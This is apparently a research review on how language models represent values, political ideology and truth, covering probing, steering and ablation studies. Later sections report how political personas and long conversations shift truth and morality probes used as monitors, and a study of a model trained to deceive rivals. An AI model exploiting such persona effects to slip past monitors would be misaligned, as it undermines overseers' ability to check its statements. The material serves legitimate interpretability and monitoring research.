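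The gate is meant to detect whether a value is relevant, but its vector separates upholding the value from violating it. Suppose a model is considering whether to take a bribe. Integrity is relevant, but if the activation leans towards taking the bribe, its cosine with the integrity vector may be low. The gate would then stay closed when steering is most needed. A second direction, fitted to separate texts that involve integrity from texts that don't, would be a better gate.

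### Values that guide behaviour or knowledge of what people write

A model could represent Schwartz's circle of values without having any values of its own. People who praise achievement are likely to admire power too, and learning this helps a model predict human text. A model that learned enough such patterns would place achievement and power close together, whether or not they influenced its own choices.

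Several results favour this explanation. The circle is clearer in the Qwen base model than in its Instruct version, even though the base model imitates many writers and has a less settled default stance. Larger models, which have generally learned more about what people write, also show clearer circles. The circle weakens when fewer of the arguments have several labels, as expected if it partly reflects which values people mention together.

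Models can also describe values other than those they express. *Accurate in space, unreliable in time* (2026) had models estimate how people in a given country and survey period would answer the cultural map's questions. Their estimates captured differences between countries better than changes over time. A model that can describe both Danish and Vietnamese values must represent many values that don't determine its own answers.

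The steering results are the main evidence that the directions affect behaviour. Adding a power vector made a model seek more power in games that involved no questionnaire, and steering towards one of Schwartz's values affected neighbouring values more than others. But steering may only make the model imitate a power-hungry person, much as a prompt would. A feature can also respond to a concept without influencing behaviour much. *Mechanistic Knobs in LLMs* (Zhang, Wang and Su, 2026) found this for personality, where some SAE features that responded to descriptions of a trait had little effect on the model's output when used for steering.

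One useful control would be to repeat the circle analysis on a text-embedding model, which turns text into vectors for search and makes no choices. If its vectors formed an equally clear circle, the circle in a language model would not be evidence of values that guide behaviour.

All four studies tested their vectors by adding them, but ablation would test the question more directly. Researchers could remove the power direction from an unsteered model, then measure how much power the model seeks in the MACHIAVELLI games and how well it recognises power in other people's writing. Recognition could be measured with a task like the one in *Which Values Do LLMs Confuse?* (2026), which asks models to name the Schwartz value that a text expresses and doesn't measure their own preferences. If only power-seeking fell, the direction would be helping to guide the model's choices, whereas if only recognition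 got worse, it would represent knowledge about people.

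## One political axis or several

Schwartz's values and the cultural map need at least two dimensions, but most political probes give each person or text a single left-right score. Whether one score is enough depends on what "one-dimensional" means.

### Four meanings and their tests

| Claim | Test | Result if there is one axis |
|---|---|---|
| One direction predicts the labels on every issue | Cross-issue transfer: fit a probe on one issue and try it on others | It does nearly as well as probes fitted to those issues |
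| Directions learned on different issues coincide | Cosine similarity | Cosines close to 1, allowing for noise |
| Nothing predictive remains without that direction | Remove the direction, fit a new probe, repeat | The new probe can only guess |
| One direction accounts for the model's behaviour | Ablate one direction, then several together | Removing more directions has no further effect |

A probe trained on one issue can work well on another even if the two issues have different directions. Suppose a tax probe has an AUC of 0.95 on texts about taxes, the gap between left and right is equally large in texts about immigration, and the noise is the same in every direction. If the tax and immigration directions have a cosine of c, only a fraction c of the immigration gap lies along the tax direction. The tax probe's AUC on immigration is then Φ(1.645c), which is 0.91 for c = 0.8 and 0.79 for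 c = 0.5. An AUC of 0.79 is far better than guessing, but the right comparison is with a probe trained on immigration, which would reach 0.95.

Reblitz-Richardson describes three patterns in the cosines between moral directions, which could also occur among political directions. In collapse, all the directions converge and the average cosine approaches 1. In isolation, the average approaches 0. In integration, the directions are distinct but related, so the cosines fall in between. If four political directions all have a cosine of c with one another, the direction they share accounts for (1 + 3c)/4 of their total squared length. This is 25% for c = 0, 63% for c = 0.5 and 93% for c = 0.9. Because noise lowers cosines, researchers should also fit each issue's direction twice, on separate halves of its texts. The cosine between these two fits is the most one could expect between different issues.

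Removing a direction from the activations and fitting a new probe can suggest either one political axis or several, depending on which direction the researcher removes. *LEACE* (2023), which introduces a method for erasing concepts from activations, proves that linear predictors do no better than a constant guess exactly when every class has the same average activation. With only two classes, such as Democrat and Republican, removing the mean-difference direction makes the averages equal. A new linear probe then fails, so the test indicates one dimension even if the model represents the parties as differing on ten unrelated issues.

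Removing a probe's direction causes the opposite error. In the earlier example with two numbers, the groups differed only on the first number, and the best probe was (1, −0.9). Removing that direction leaves the variation along (0.9, 1), where the group averages still differ, and a new probe has an AUC of 0.63. A researcher would wrongly count this as a second political dimension.

The choice of measure matters too. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (2026) points out that a linear score can still be informative by AUC when the averages are equal, because the theorem is about prediction error, while AUC measures how well a score ranks pairs. Non-linear predictors may also recover the label.

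Removing a direction is more informative when each issue has its own labels. A researcher could remove the mean difference for taxes and then fit a new probe for immigration. This is a strict test of whether the two issues share a single direction. Even if their directions have a cosine of 0.9, the immigration difference keeps √(1 − 0.9²), or 44%, of its length after the removal, and a good probe might still detect it.

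Ablation experiments also need to measure each issue separately, for the same reason. The researcher would first remove the tax direction and measure how much the model's statements change on taxes and on immigration. The researcher would then remove the whole subspace containing every combination of the tax and immigration directions, and compare the effect with that of removing random subspaces of the same size. If one axis drives both issues, removing the tax direction alone should change the statements on immigration almost as much as removing the whole subspace. None of the political experiments described so far included this test.

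### Why votes in Congress fall on one line

Labels from US politics can make one axis look sufficient even if politicians' views have many dimensions. In *Polarization and Ideology*, Aldrich, Montgomery and Sparks (2014) simulated votes by artificial legislators and estimated the legislators' positions from those votes, using a method closely related to DW-NOMINATE. When the two parties were far enough apart on even a few issues, the method found only one or two dimensions, whether the legislators' preferences actually had one dimension or fifteen.

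A single axis can account for most of the variation in lawmakers' positions even when positions on different issues are unrelated within each party. Suppose a legislature has two equally large parties and its members hold positions on ten issues. On every issue the party averages are −3 and 3, and lawmakers deviate from their party's average with a standard deviation of 1. The deviations on different issues are unrelated, so a Democrat who is unusually conservative on taxes is no more likely than other Democrats to be conservative on guns. Across the whole legislature, positions on any two issues still correlate at 9/(9 + 1) = 0.9, and a single axis accounts for (1 + 9 × 0.9)/10, or 91%, of the variation. Within either party, no axis accounts for more than 10%.

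Aldrich and colleagues therefore recommend analysing each party separately. When they did this for the US Senate since 1945, they found relatively weak evidence for a low number of dimensions. Their argument could also explain why civil rights and abortion, which once didn't fit the main left–right dimension, now do. The parties may have taken opposing sides on these issues without any deeper change in how people's views fit together.

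Combining many votes has a similar effect. *The Dimensionality of Congressional Voting Reconsidered* examined votes from 1955 to 2008 one bill at a time and found that complex patterns were the norm. Grouping the votes at higher levels made the liberal–conservative dimension look more dominant.

These features of the labels limit what a probe can show. A model could have separate directions for taxes, guns and abortion, and a weighted sum of them would still predict DW-NOMINATE well, because most Republicans are on the same side of all three. Party labels are even less informative about the number of dimensions, since they record only two groups. High accuracy on either kind of label supports the claim that one direction predicts the labels, but not the other three claims.

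Ordinary users' economic and social views are much less closely correlated. *Talking Politics with Artificial Intelligence* (Zu, 2026) used GPT-4.1-mini to analyse users' messages in 4.3 million chatbot conversations. Where users expressed a political position, the model scored it on an economic and a social scale, each from −2 (left or progressive) to 2 (right or conservative). The correlation between the two scores was only 0.21, 0.27 and 0.36 in the three collections of conversations. Even at 0.36, one score accounts for 13% of the variation in the other.

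Errors in scoring make these correlations too low. Economic scores from a second model, Claude Haiku 4.5, correlated at about 0.71 with those from GPT-4.1-mini. If the social scores are equally reliable and the errors are independent, the true correlations would be about 0.30 to 0.51, still far below the 0.9 in the congressional example. However, the users aren't a representative sample, and only 8 to 28% of the political conversations in each collection contained an explicit stance.

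A weak correlation also doesn't prove there are two dimensions. *The Structure of Political Choices* (2021) distinguishes dimensionality from constraint, which is how tightly people's positions on different issues are tied together. People might have only a left–right position, but follow it so loosely that their answers on taxes only weakly predict their answers on abortion. Adding a second axis wouldn't improve the prediction, because the remaining variation would be noise.

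Prediction on new data can separate these cases. In *Two Fault Lines*, Andreou and Sirivianos (2026) fitted one, two and three axes to 213 million ratings of Community Notes, the corrections that users of X write for misleading posts. A second axis improved predictions of ratings left out of the fitting, while a third added little. They interpret the main axis as left–right politics and the second as trust in institutions. A second axis learned from other topics also predicted ratings of notes on COVID and Ukraine, so it wasn't just a label for subject matter.

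Researchers could apply the same method to activations. They could fit one, two or three shared directions to activations from texts on several issues, then use a few labelled examples from another issue to choose how to combine them. If two directions consistently predicted the rest of that issue's labels better than one, this would be evidence of a second political dimension that isn't specific to one topic.

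### Four political directions in eight models

Hu and colleagues built separate directions for the four dimensions of 8values, an online political quiz. They collected 970 news headlines on 17 topics from AllSides, a website that compares news coverage, and asked GPT-4o to write left-leaning and right-leaning statements about them. The instructions included keywords for each side, such as "progressive tax" and "flat tax". The resulting dataset had about 10,000 items.

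The researchers tested eight open models with 1 to 8 billion parameters: three Llama 3 models, two Gemma models, two Qwen3 models and Mistral-7B. At every layer, they learned directions in three ways: the mean difference, the first principal component (the direction along which the differences between paired statements vary most) and a logistic regression probe. The table shows each method's best accuracy in Llama3-8B on held-out statements.

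| Dimension | Left end / right end | Mean difference | Principal component | Probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Economic | Equality / market | 0.97 | 0.94 | 0.99 |
| Diplomatic | Globe / nation | 0.98 | 0.83 | 0.99 |
| Civil | Liberty / authority | 0.87 | 0.79 | 0.92 |
| Society | Progress / tradition | 0.87 | 0.81 | 0.97 |

The probe's accuracy, averaged over the four dimensions, was 0.92 to 0.96 in every model. The mean difference ranged from 0.64 to 0.92 and the principal component from 0.50 to 0.84. Part of this gap comes from the scoring rule. The probe includes a fitted constant, but the other methods classify a statement by whether its projection is above or below zero. If all the projections are positive, every statement gets the same label and accuracy is about 0.50, even if the projections rank the statements perfectly. This may be why the mean difference scored only 0.51 on diplomatic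 statements in Gemma-1B, compared with 0.96 for the probe.

High accuracy is also easier to reach here than on real political text. GPT-4o wrote the statements from lists of opposing keywords, so a probe could do well by recognising that vocabulary. The researchers also added "The leaning is" to the end of each statement, which prompts the model to name a leaning at the point where they read its activations. When they compared different prompts, this phrase improved accuracy most.

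### Equality, authority and the word "regulation"

Hu and colleagues argue that a single left–right axis mixes up different concepts. Their main evidence comes from comparing directions in Llama3-8B. The principal-component directions for economic equality, which they class as left, and civil authority, which they class as right, had a similarity of 0.85 at layer 8 and −0.17 at layer 28. They conclude that deeper layers gradually separate the concepts.

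The early similarity between economic equality and authority statements may be meaningful, because both can call for more state control. The keywords for both include "regulation", along with "planned economy" for equality and "centralization" for authority. A plot of layer 20 shows a related overlap between market and liberty statements. Left-wing positions need not all resemble one another, and these pairings would occur if the model represented state control as a separate concept, which a left–right axis would miss.

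The similarity could instead come from something nonpolitical. In the researchers' plots, left and right statements nearly overlap in early layers. A principal component there might follow sentence length or tone, and two such components could be similar for that reason. The mean difference is less prone to this problem, so repeating the comparison with it at layer 8 would help test this.

The small cosine at layer 28 is better evidence that the economic and civil directions differ. However, the paper's criterion for successful separation also requires strong correlations within each dimension, which the method partly guarantees. By default, the researchers define the right-leaning direction as the reverse of the left-leaning one, so the two are perfectly negatively correlated in any model.

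*Ideology as a Problem* (2026) examined how Llama-3-8B and Qwen-2.5-7B represent political texts about the economy and globalisation. Within each issue, left, centre and right texts lay roughly in order along one dominant direction. This supports one axis per issue, but does not show whether the two axes are the same.

### New statements and steered answers

Hu and colleagues also trained a single-axis probe on all four dimensions at once, using only left and right labels. It too did well on held-out statements, so one direction was enough to predict most labels in the original dataset. They then tested the probes on new statements based on the 8values questionnaire and an AllSides quiz about readers' own bias. In Llama3-8B, the single-axis probe was less accurate on these statements, while the separate probes remained accurate.

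This result favours separate directions, but the comparison gave them an advantage. The researchers tested each specialised probe on statements from its own dimension, so they had already chosen the relevant probe for each statement. A monitor reading ordinary conversations would have to select the probe itself. The questionnaire also comes from the quiz that supplied the training data's definitions of left and right, so the new statements are not entirely independent of that data.

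The researchers also ran each specialised probe on all the new statements together. They plot the accuracies without giving figures, and discuss them only in comparison with the single-axis probe. This is a version of the transfer test. If a probe fitted only to economic statements correctly classifies statements about religion and abortion, the dimensions have a direction in common. High accuracy would therefore be evidence for a shared axis, even though the paper presents its probes as evidence for separating the dimensions. A table of each of the four probes' accuracy on each of the four kinds of statement would show how well the probes transfer, which is unclear from the plot.

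To steer a model, the researchers added a direction to its activations in layers 15 to 25, because changes in middle layers had worked best. They asked Mistral-7B whether inheritance is a legitimate form of wealth. When they pushed it left, the output was that inheritance doesn't necessarily reflect personal effort. An equally strong push to the right produced an answer describing inheritance as "a fantastic way to pass on assets and values", and a slightly stronger one produced a string of phrases such as "fully support agree agree".

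The researchers also converted the activations at each layer into the words the model would most likely produce from them. For a statement about taxing the rich to help the poor, steering the model to the right changed these words from positive to negative. In the last two layers, "subject" replaced the negative words, which the researchers interpret as the start of a reply that the question is subjective. Steering thus changed the model's intermediate activations, but not necessarily the opinion it would express.

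Some topics, including health care, were hard to steer. The researchers suggest that the economic direction may reflect American arguments because the news they used was mostly American, whereas public health care is a normal part of politics in many European countries.

None of these examples tests whether the four directions control separate behaviours. The economic steering that changed an answer about inheritance might also have changed answers about abortion or religion. A questionnaire could measure these side effects. *Auditing Alignment Controllability in LLMs via Political Axes* (2026) used 70 questions, scored on economic, diplomatic, government and social axes, to measure how 12 ideological prompts shifted seven models' answers. Asking the same questions after steering along each of Hu and colleagues' directions would give a four-by-four table of each direction's effect on each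 axis. Large changes on the intended axis and small ones on the others would support the view that the directions control separate behaviours.

### The European Parliament

A left–right direction learned from American politicians might not fit other countries. Nourji repeated Kim and colleagues' name-based experiment with 695 members of the European Parliament who served between 1999 and 2004. In the prompts, Nourji asked for a statement by "a politician in the European Parliament". The labels came from the political scientists Simon Hix, Abdul Noury and Gérard Roland, who applied the method behind DW-NOMINATE to the parliament's votes. Their first dimension runs from left to right, and their second runs from support for European integration to opposition.

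New probes could predict the left–right scores in all three models, but less well than for Congress.

| Model | US Congress | US Congress, estimated within a party | European Parliament |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 0.854 | 0.42 | 0.415 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.881 | 0.52 | 0.667 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.833 | 0.33 | 0.458 |

Probes for American lawmakers from the same years reached 0.80 to 0.87, so the age of the European data doesn't explain the drop. Nourji suggests that the models were trained on less text about European members, that much of that text isn't in English, and that the parliament's left–right dimension may differ from the American one. The European probes also overfitted more. Scores for the best European heads fell by 0.08 to 0.17 from the training half to the held-out half, compared with 0.01 to 0.02 for Congress.

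The structure of the labels may also account for much of the gap, because the divide between two parties contributes heavily to the 0.854 for Congress, and a parliament with many parties has less of a divide like this. The middle column applies the earlier estimate for two completely separated parties, and it suggests that the models rank European members about as well as they rank Americans of the same party, or better. This comparison favours the European results, because the parliament has party groups too, and recognising a member's group should help a probe. Figures within each group and country would make the comparison fairer.

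Nourji then asked whether the same attention heads are informative in both settings. Each head has one score for how well its probe predicts American ideology and another for European ideology. Across all heads in a model, the two scores correlated at 0.85 to 0.92. They correlated at 0.48 to 0.62 with scores from a task of spelling American politicians' names backwards, and at less than 0.25 after the labels were shuffled.

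This shows that similar heads carry the information, but not that the American and European directions match. Each head in Llama-2 outputs 128 numbers, so it could hold an American direction and a European one at right angles to each other. Both probes would then score highly, and the head would rank near the top of both lists. A head would also rank high on both if it carried a lot of information about named people. The spelling task is an imperfect control for this because it changes the prompt as well as the attribute being predicted. A closer control would be to predict each politician's year of birth from the original political prompts.

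To test whether the directions match, researchers could apply the American probes to European members without refitting them, as Kim and colleagues did with news outlets, and compute the cosine between the two directions in each head. They could also test for a second political axis by training a probe on the parliament's existing scores for European integration. This would show whether the models represent the dispute over integration separately from left and right.

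### Two single lines and an incomplete ablation

One well-chosen direction in Llama 3.1 predicts very well whether a tweet is Republican or Democratic, which supports a single political axis in that sense. A trained probe reached an AUC of 0.945, while the mean difference between the two groups of tweets reached 0.715. Tam argues from this gap that partisanship has several dimensions, but that doesn't follow, because both methods use a single direction and give each tweet one number.

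Correlated noise can produce the gap, as in the earlier example with two numbers. If the scores follow bell curves with equal spread, an AUC of 0.715 means that the party averages are 0.80 standard deviations apart, and 0.945 means that they are 2.26 apart. To raise the AUC from the lower figure to the higher one, the probe must cancel 87% of the variance in the noise along the mean difference. In the two-number example, raising the correlation from 0.9 to 0.93 would be enough to cancel that much. An activation has 4,096 numbers, and any of them can contribute to the cancellation.

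The SAE features are somewhat better evidence for several dimensions. In Tam's follow-up, separate partisan features respond to crime and inflation and to advocacy on abortion and guns, so the partisan direction could be a sum of narrower ones. But a large SAE can also split a single leaning by topic, producing separate "conservative on crime" and "conservative on inflation" features even if the model uses one left–right direction for both.

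Tam's best evidence for separate directions on different issues is that, after ablation, some completions still leaned right and others left. Removing a weighted sum of those directions would leave a different remnant on each issue, which could produce this mix. But Tam acknowledges that later layers may instead have restored the signal.

Even if the model has only one political dimension, the ablation may also have left a political lean because it removed the wrong direction. Tam removed the probe's direction rather than the mean difference, and the difference in AUC shows that the two aren't parallel. The average Republican and Democratic activations therefore still differ after the ablation. By the theorem in *LEACE*, a new linear probe could then still detect party at layer 18, and the model's later layers could use the same information.

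Refitting a probe after the ablation would show how much party information remained. Repeating the ablation with the mean difference, at every layer from 18 onwards, would then address the concerns that the first ablation may have used the wrong direction and that later layers may have restored the signal. If the model's answers still leaned different ways on different issues, and did so more than its unsteered answers to the same prompts, separate political directions would become the more likely explanation.

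## How a change of persona or conversation changes the readings

Researchers have mostly tested political and moral probes on the same kind of prompt they used to fit them. A deployed chatbot might receive a system prompt (a standing instruction given before the conversation) telling it to speak as a conservative commentator, or a user might argue with it for fifty turns. Either can change the activations that a probe reads.

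### What a fixed probe takes for granted

A probe scores an activation h as w·h + b, where the weights w and the constant b stay fixed after fitting. The score keeps its meaning only if true statements still differ from false ones along w. Even then, the probe's classification of a claim changes if the claim's activation crosses the cut-off.

Accuracy on ordinary statements is a poor check on either condition. Suppose a truth probe labels 97% of statements correctly, and a persona then rotates the direction separating true from false until its cosine with w is 0.8. As with the tax probe applied to immigration, the gap between true and false statements along w shrinks to 80% of its size. If the scores follow bell curves with the same noise in every direction, accuracy falls only to 93%. If the persona shifts only the model's representations of claims about elections, accuracy on statements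 about films won't change.

In the simplest case, a persona would add one vector p to every activation. Every score would then change by the same amount, w·p, so the statements would keep their order. In related work, *The Assistant Axis* (2026) links a model's default assistant character to a single direction and tracks how far the model moves along it.

### The same words under four system prompts

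Kozlowski, Mintz and Lee (2026), in *Persona Perspectives*, tested whether a persona also changes how concepts relate to one another. They gave models one of two political prompts, "Respond as an American liberal Democrat" or "Respond as an American conservative Republican". For comparison, they used an empty system prompt and one asking for a helpful AI assistant. They mainly studied Llama 3.1 8B and repeated the analysis on seven other models with 4 to 70 billion parameters.

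In *Semantic Structure of Feature Space in Large Language Models*, Kozlowski and Boutyline (2026) computed a vector for each of 9,493 common English words. They put each word into five short prompts, such as a request for a definition, and averaged the activations at the last token in layer 24 of 32. They also built 33 semantic axes, such as good–bad and soft–hard, by averaging the differences between ten pairs of opposites for each axis. The words' positions on these axes correlated with ratings by American survey respondents, at above 0.3 for the worst axis and above 0.8 for the best.

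Kozlowski, Mintz and Lee recomputed the word vectors and the axes under each system prompt. With no prompt, a word's position on the liberal–conservative axis was unrelated to its position on the good–bad axis (r = 0.02), and with the assistant prompt the correlation was weak (0.21). Under the liberal and conservative personas, words closer to the persona's own end of the political axis were also closer to "good" (0.75 and 0.79, respectively).

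The angles between the axes changed in the same way. The cosine between "liberal" and "good" was 0.39 under the liberal persona and −0.47 under the conservative one. Between "liberal" and "us" (as opposed to "them"), it was 0.52 and −0.48.

Much of this could be the persona favoring a group named in the prompt. An easy control would be to prompt the model to respond as a supporter of some football club, which might move that club's name closer to "good" in the same way. Other changes are harder to explain this way because the prompts don't mention the concepts involved. "Hard" had a cosine of 0.29 with "good" under the conservative persona and about zero under the liberal one. "Collective" had a cosine of 0.38 with "successful" under the liberal persona and close to zero under the conservative one.

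The model also prepares its reply at the last token of a prompt, so these vectors may partly encode what the persona is about to write about a word. But the differences between the personas don't seem confined to that token. When the researchers averaged over all the tokens after the system prompt, the differences were about half as large but had nearly the same pattern (r = 0.95).

### Agreement with other models and with partisan text

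For each of the 528 pairs of axes, Kozlowski and colleagues subtracted the cosine under the conservative persona from the cosine under the liberal one. Three quarters of the way through the network, the average pairwise correlation of these differences across the eight models was 0.84.

They also trained word2vec, an older method that gives each word one fixed vector, separately on liberal and conservative news, podcasts and campaign emails, with 69 million tokens for each side. The differences between the two sets of word vectors correlated with the differences between personas at 0.64 on average. A one-sentence prompt therefore changes the relations among concepts in roughly the way that training on one side's texts would.

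A few large values may account for much of this agreement. In Llama 3.1 8B, the average pair of axes changed by 0.099, but the five pairs involving the liberal–conservative axis that changed most moved by 0.76 to 1.00. If the other changes follow a bell curve, these five pairs make up about a third of the total squared change. Any model playing a partisan is likely to reverse them, which would raise the correlation even if the models agreed on little else. Repeating the comparison without the liberal–conservative axis would show how much the models agree on the remaining pairs.

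### Side effects of steering

Steering along one axis also changes judgments on others. Kozlowski and Boutyline found that, without a persona, these side effects are roughly proportional to the cosine between the two axes. For instance, steering "piano" towards "beautiful" should make the model more likely to call a piano soft.

The persona study repeated this test with 1,000 words and all 1,056 pairs of a steered axis and a different rated axis. The table shows how well each set of angles predicted the side effects.

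| Persona being steered | Its own angles | The assistant's angles | The opposite persona's angles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liberal | 0.59 | 0.54 | 0.44 |
| Conservative | 0.74 | 0.64 | 0.57 |

Differences between the personas' angles also predicted differences between their side effects (r = 0.69), which shows that the changed geometry matters for the output. One possible reason is that each persona has its own vector for every axis. The liberal persona's vector for "collective" contains more of the "good" direction, so adding it would make "good" a more likely answer even if the later layers worked identically under both personas. The later layers may also respond differently, and steering the liberal persona with the conservative persona's vectors would show whether they do.

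### Truth and morality monitors under a political persona

Kozlowski and colleagues then tested how this affects monitoring. They compiled 9,192 uncontroversial statements based on Wikipedia, half of them false, such as the claim that *2001: A Space Odyssey* is a romantic comedy. They also compiled 8,000 first-person actions, such as lying to a supervisor about being sick. They held out 1,840 statements and 400 actions for testing and used the rest to develop truth probes and morality probes. The system prompt was empty during training, and the probes read the last token before the reply. They used three kinds of probe: a logistic regression on the whole activation, a logistic regression on eight SAE features, and a weighted set of vectors for words such as "accurate" and "unethical".

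Without a persona, truth probes were 94 to 99% accurate on new uncontroversial statements, and morality probes were about 99% accurate. Both kinds stayed accurate under the political personas, except the SAE truth probe, which fell from 97% to 88% under the conservative persona.

The researchers then applied the same probes to 360 contested factual claims and 300 contested actions, on topics such as election integrity, abortion and gun ownership. GPT-5-mini had predicted which side would endorse each one. The verdicts largely followed the persona:

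- For conservative moral stances, the median probability of "acceptable" was 3 to 21% under the liberal persona, depending on the probe, and 67 to 97% under the conservative persona.
- For liberal factual claims, the logistic regression's median probability of "true" was 86% without a persona and 98% under the liberal one. Under the conservative persona, it was well below 50% for all three probes.
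- Conservative factual claims scored higher under the conservative persona than under the liberal one, but many still counted as false.

A single added vector can't explain these results, because it would move liberal and conservative claims in the same direction. The probes are fixed and still work on ordinary statements, so the most likely explanation is that the model's representations of the contested claims moved while its representation of truth stayed roughly where it was.

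In all eight models, the gap between personas was near zero in early layers and appeared about 40 to 50% of the way through the model. The direction of the effect was less consistent, and for conservative claims in Gemma 3 4B, one truth probe's readings shifted significantly opposite to the expected direction.

### Directions that reverse during a conversation

A model can also take on a role without a system prompt. Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*, fitted a factuality probe to Gemma 3 27B's activations at the word "Yes" or "No" in answers to simple questions. They measured the probe's performance by its margin, which is its score for the right answer minus its score for the wrong one, summed over many questions. A negative margin means the probe scores the wrong answers higher overall.

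The researchers began with a short exchange in which the user declares "opposite day" and the model gives two wrong answers. After this, the factuality probe's margin was negative even for basic facts, and a similar probe for ethical questions also reversed. The researchers suspected that these probes had learned which answer was appropriate to give, which is normally the correct one. They therefore refitted the factuality probe with opposite-day examples in its training data, labelled according to the facts, so that a probe that only tracked the appropriate answer would fail in training.

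In longer conversations, the new probe's readings still reversed for questions on the topic of the conversation. The researchers replayed two existing dialogues to Gemma as if it had taken part in them. One is about whether the model is conscious, and in the other it praises the power of chakras and eventually calls itself a god. Readings for general science questions did not reverse in either. Gemma's answers changed too. After the chakra dialogue, its accuracy on questions about chakras fell from 77.8% to zero, while its accuracy on general facts was still 95%.

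Several variations suggest that the role the model plays affects the readings more than the subject does. When a script had two models argue about whether they were conscious, the readings swung back and forth as the speaker changed. A science fiction story about a civilisation inside the Sun had almost no effect. Adding an exchange in which the model criticised its own claims about chakras moved the readings part of the way back. The 12-billion-parameter Gemma showed a weaker version of the same pattern, and the readings from the 4-billion-parameter version hardly changed.

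Steering along one direction made the model answer "yes" more often in an empty context but less often after the chakra dialogue. The effect did not reverse after the dialogue about consciousness. A political steering vector tuned on single questions might also fail, or have the opposite effect, late in a long conversation.

None of the dialogues was about politics, and the ethics probe reversed only when the model had been told to give opposite answers. Lampinen and colleagues also tested few conversations, because each needs its own set of questions. It is reasonable to worry that an hour of arguing about immigration might reverse a political or moral probe, but nobody in these studies has tested this.

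### A failed monitor or an accurate reading of a role

If a model is playing a conservative, a truth probe might give a high score to the claim that massive voter fraud occurred in the 2020 election. Kozlowski and colleagues regard this as a potential failure of monitoring, since a false or harmful statement could pass the check whenever the persona is sympathetic to it. But the probe may be measuring what the character holds to be true, in which case it accurately measures the adopted perspective and is mislabeled as a truth probe.

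Contested moral questions have no agreed answer to compare a reading with, so it is hard even to define what counts as a wrong reading. A reading that matches the persona's view is wrong only if the developer wanted to measure the model's default stance.

If the truth and the answer a model's role calls for always match in a probe's training data, that data can't show which one the probe tracks. *The Truth Was Never Gone* (Jayabahu, 2026) demonstrates this with a game in which a model should tell an ally the value of a secret bit, 0 or 1, and tell a rival the opposite. The two always match on ally trials. In a Gemma-2-9B model trained to deceive rivals, a probe fitted only to ally trials had an AUC of 0.006 for the truth on rival trials, almost perfectly backwards. A probe fitted to both kinds of trial had an AUC of 1.000 on the same activations. The truth was therefore still linearly readable,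 but the prompt stated the bit, so the probe may have been reading a stored copy of it.

The truth probes in the persona study have the same ambiguity. Without a persona, a true statement about a film is also one the assistant would affirm, so the probes could be tracking either property. Their accuracy on such statements under the political personas doesn't resolve this, because liberals and conservatives agree on facts such as whether *2001* is a romantic comedy.

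Lampinen and colleagues' opposite-day training removes only part of the ambiguity. A character playing opposite day knows the facts and deliberately misstates them, so those examples separate the truth from the answer given but not from what the character believes. That ambiguity remains in the chakra dialogue, where the self-declared god presumably believes in chakras.

### Evidence from personas that get facts wrong

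A better test uses characters who are mistaken about settled facts. Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023), in *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models*, fine-tuned models to make systematic errors whenever the name "Bob" appeared in the prompt. Probes trained only on truthful contexts, which contained the name "Alice" instead, mostly kept tracking the correct answer in Bob's contexts. The probes worked best in middle layers and less predictably in later ones. The best method recovered 89% of the AUC gap between untruthful and truthful contexts.

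Sturgeon, Africa and Black (2026), in *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?*, used 15 historical personas, including Charles Darwin. For each, they compared falsehoods the person would have believed, such as the existence of a luminiferous aether, with ones the person would have rejected. When a prompt told Llama 3.3 70B to play the role, truth scores shifted in favour of the believed falsehoods relative to the rejected ones for every persona. But the shift was small: the two kinds of falsehood still had similar scores, and the believed ones still scored as false. Fine-tuning the model on in-character answers gave a similar result. When challenged on one of the character's false beliefs, the fine-tuned model stood by it only 14% of the time. A more intensive form of character training raised this to 62% and also moved the truth scores further.

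These results seem to conflict with the persona study, in which a single sentence reversed many verdicts. One possible reason is that the studies probed different tokens. Sturgeon and colleagues used the last token of the statement, while Kozlowski and colleagues used the last token before the reply, where a persona has the largest effect. A probe at that position may be detecting whether the model is about to agree or disagree. The difference in subject matter may also contribute, since models are trained on far more text asserting each side of the abortion debate than text defending the aether.

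Preference probes fit the adopted-perspective interpretation better than truth probes do. In *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models*, Gilg, Beckmann and colleagues (2026) fitted a probe to a default assistant's choices between tasks. The probe also predicted the choices of an "evil" persona (r = 0.24), although those choices correlated negatively with the assistant's (−0.15). In Qwen-3.5-122B, switching between Democrat and Republican prompts reversed which side's political statements scored higher. In Gemma-3-27B, the two sides' scores were far apart under the Democrat prompt and almost level under the Republican one.

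The moral acceptability probes are probably better described as measuring what the character approves of. Whether truth probes likewise measure what the character believes may depend on the layer and the token.

A reading can also shift without a change in perspective. *Truth-value judgment in language models* (2024) found that context with no bearing on a sentence's truth can shift its reading considerably. An irrelevant system prompt of the same length as the persona prompt would therefore be a useful baseline.

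### Experiments that would decide between them

The most direct experiment would give the model a persona that rejects ordinary facts, such as a believer in a flat Earth, and apply the existing truth probes without refitting them. If claims that the Earth is flat scored as true, the probes would be tracking the character's beliefs. Taking readings at the end of the claim and just before the reply would test whether the conflicting results are explained by where the reading is taken.

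Researchers could also train a new probe on the model's activations while it plays several characters with mistaken beliefs, label each claim by whether it is actually true, and test the probe on a new character and new topics. If the probe classified the claim about voter fraud correctly under the conservative persona, the model would still be representing the truth and the original monitor would have missed it. This test works only for contested claims that have a factual answer.

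Kozlowski and colleagues collected Llama's answers to every contested statement under both personas, and noted that even the conservative persona seldom denied climate change. These answers could be used to test the probe further. If it measures the adopted perspective, its score should change on the statements where Llama's answers change between personas and stay the same on the rest. Comparing scores with answers statement by statement would be more informative than comparing medians.

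Refitting a probe for each persona can produce differences that come from the fitting and not from the model. When Jayabahu varied the system prompt of Llama-3.1-8B, a refitted probe and a fixed one were both perfectly accurate on one variant's honest examples. On that variant's deceptive examples, the refitted probe had an AUC of 0.080 and the fixed one had an AUC of 0.986.

A developer who only wants the default stance can avoid much of the problem by taking every reading in a new conversation with an empty system prompt, including when comparing checkpoints during training. Monitoring real conversations is harder. Mahadik and Skapars (2026), in *Do Linear Probes Generalize Better in Persona Coordinates?*, reduced each activation to three numbers, its positions along the main directions in which a set of personas differ. Probes for deception and flattery trained on these numbers usually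 transferred better to new datasets than probes trained on full activations. For politics, though, coordinates built from liberal and conservative personas would probably help a probe detect which role the model is playing, but not the stance it would take without a role.

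## Detecting value drift during fine-tuning

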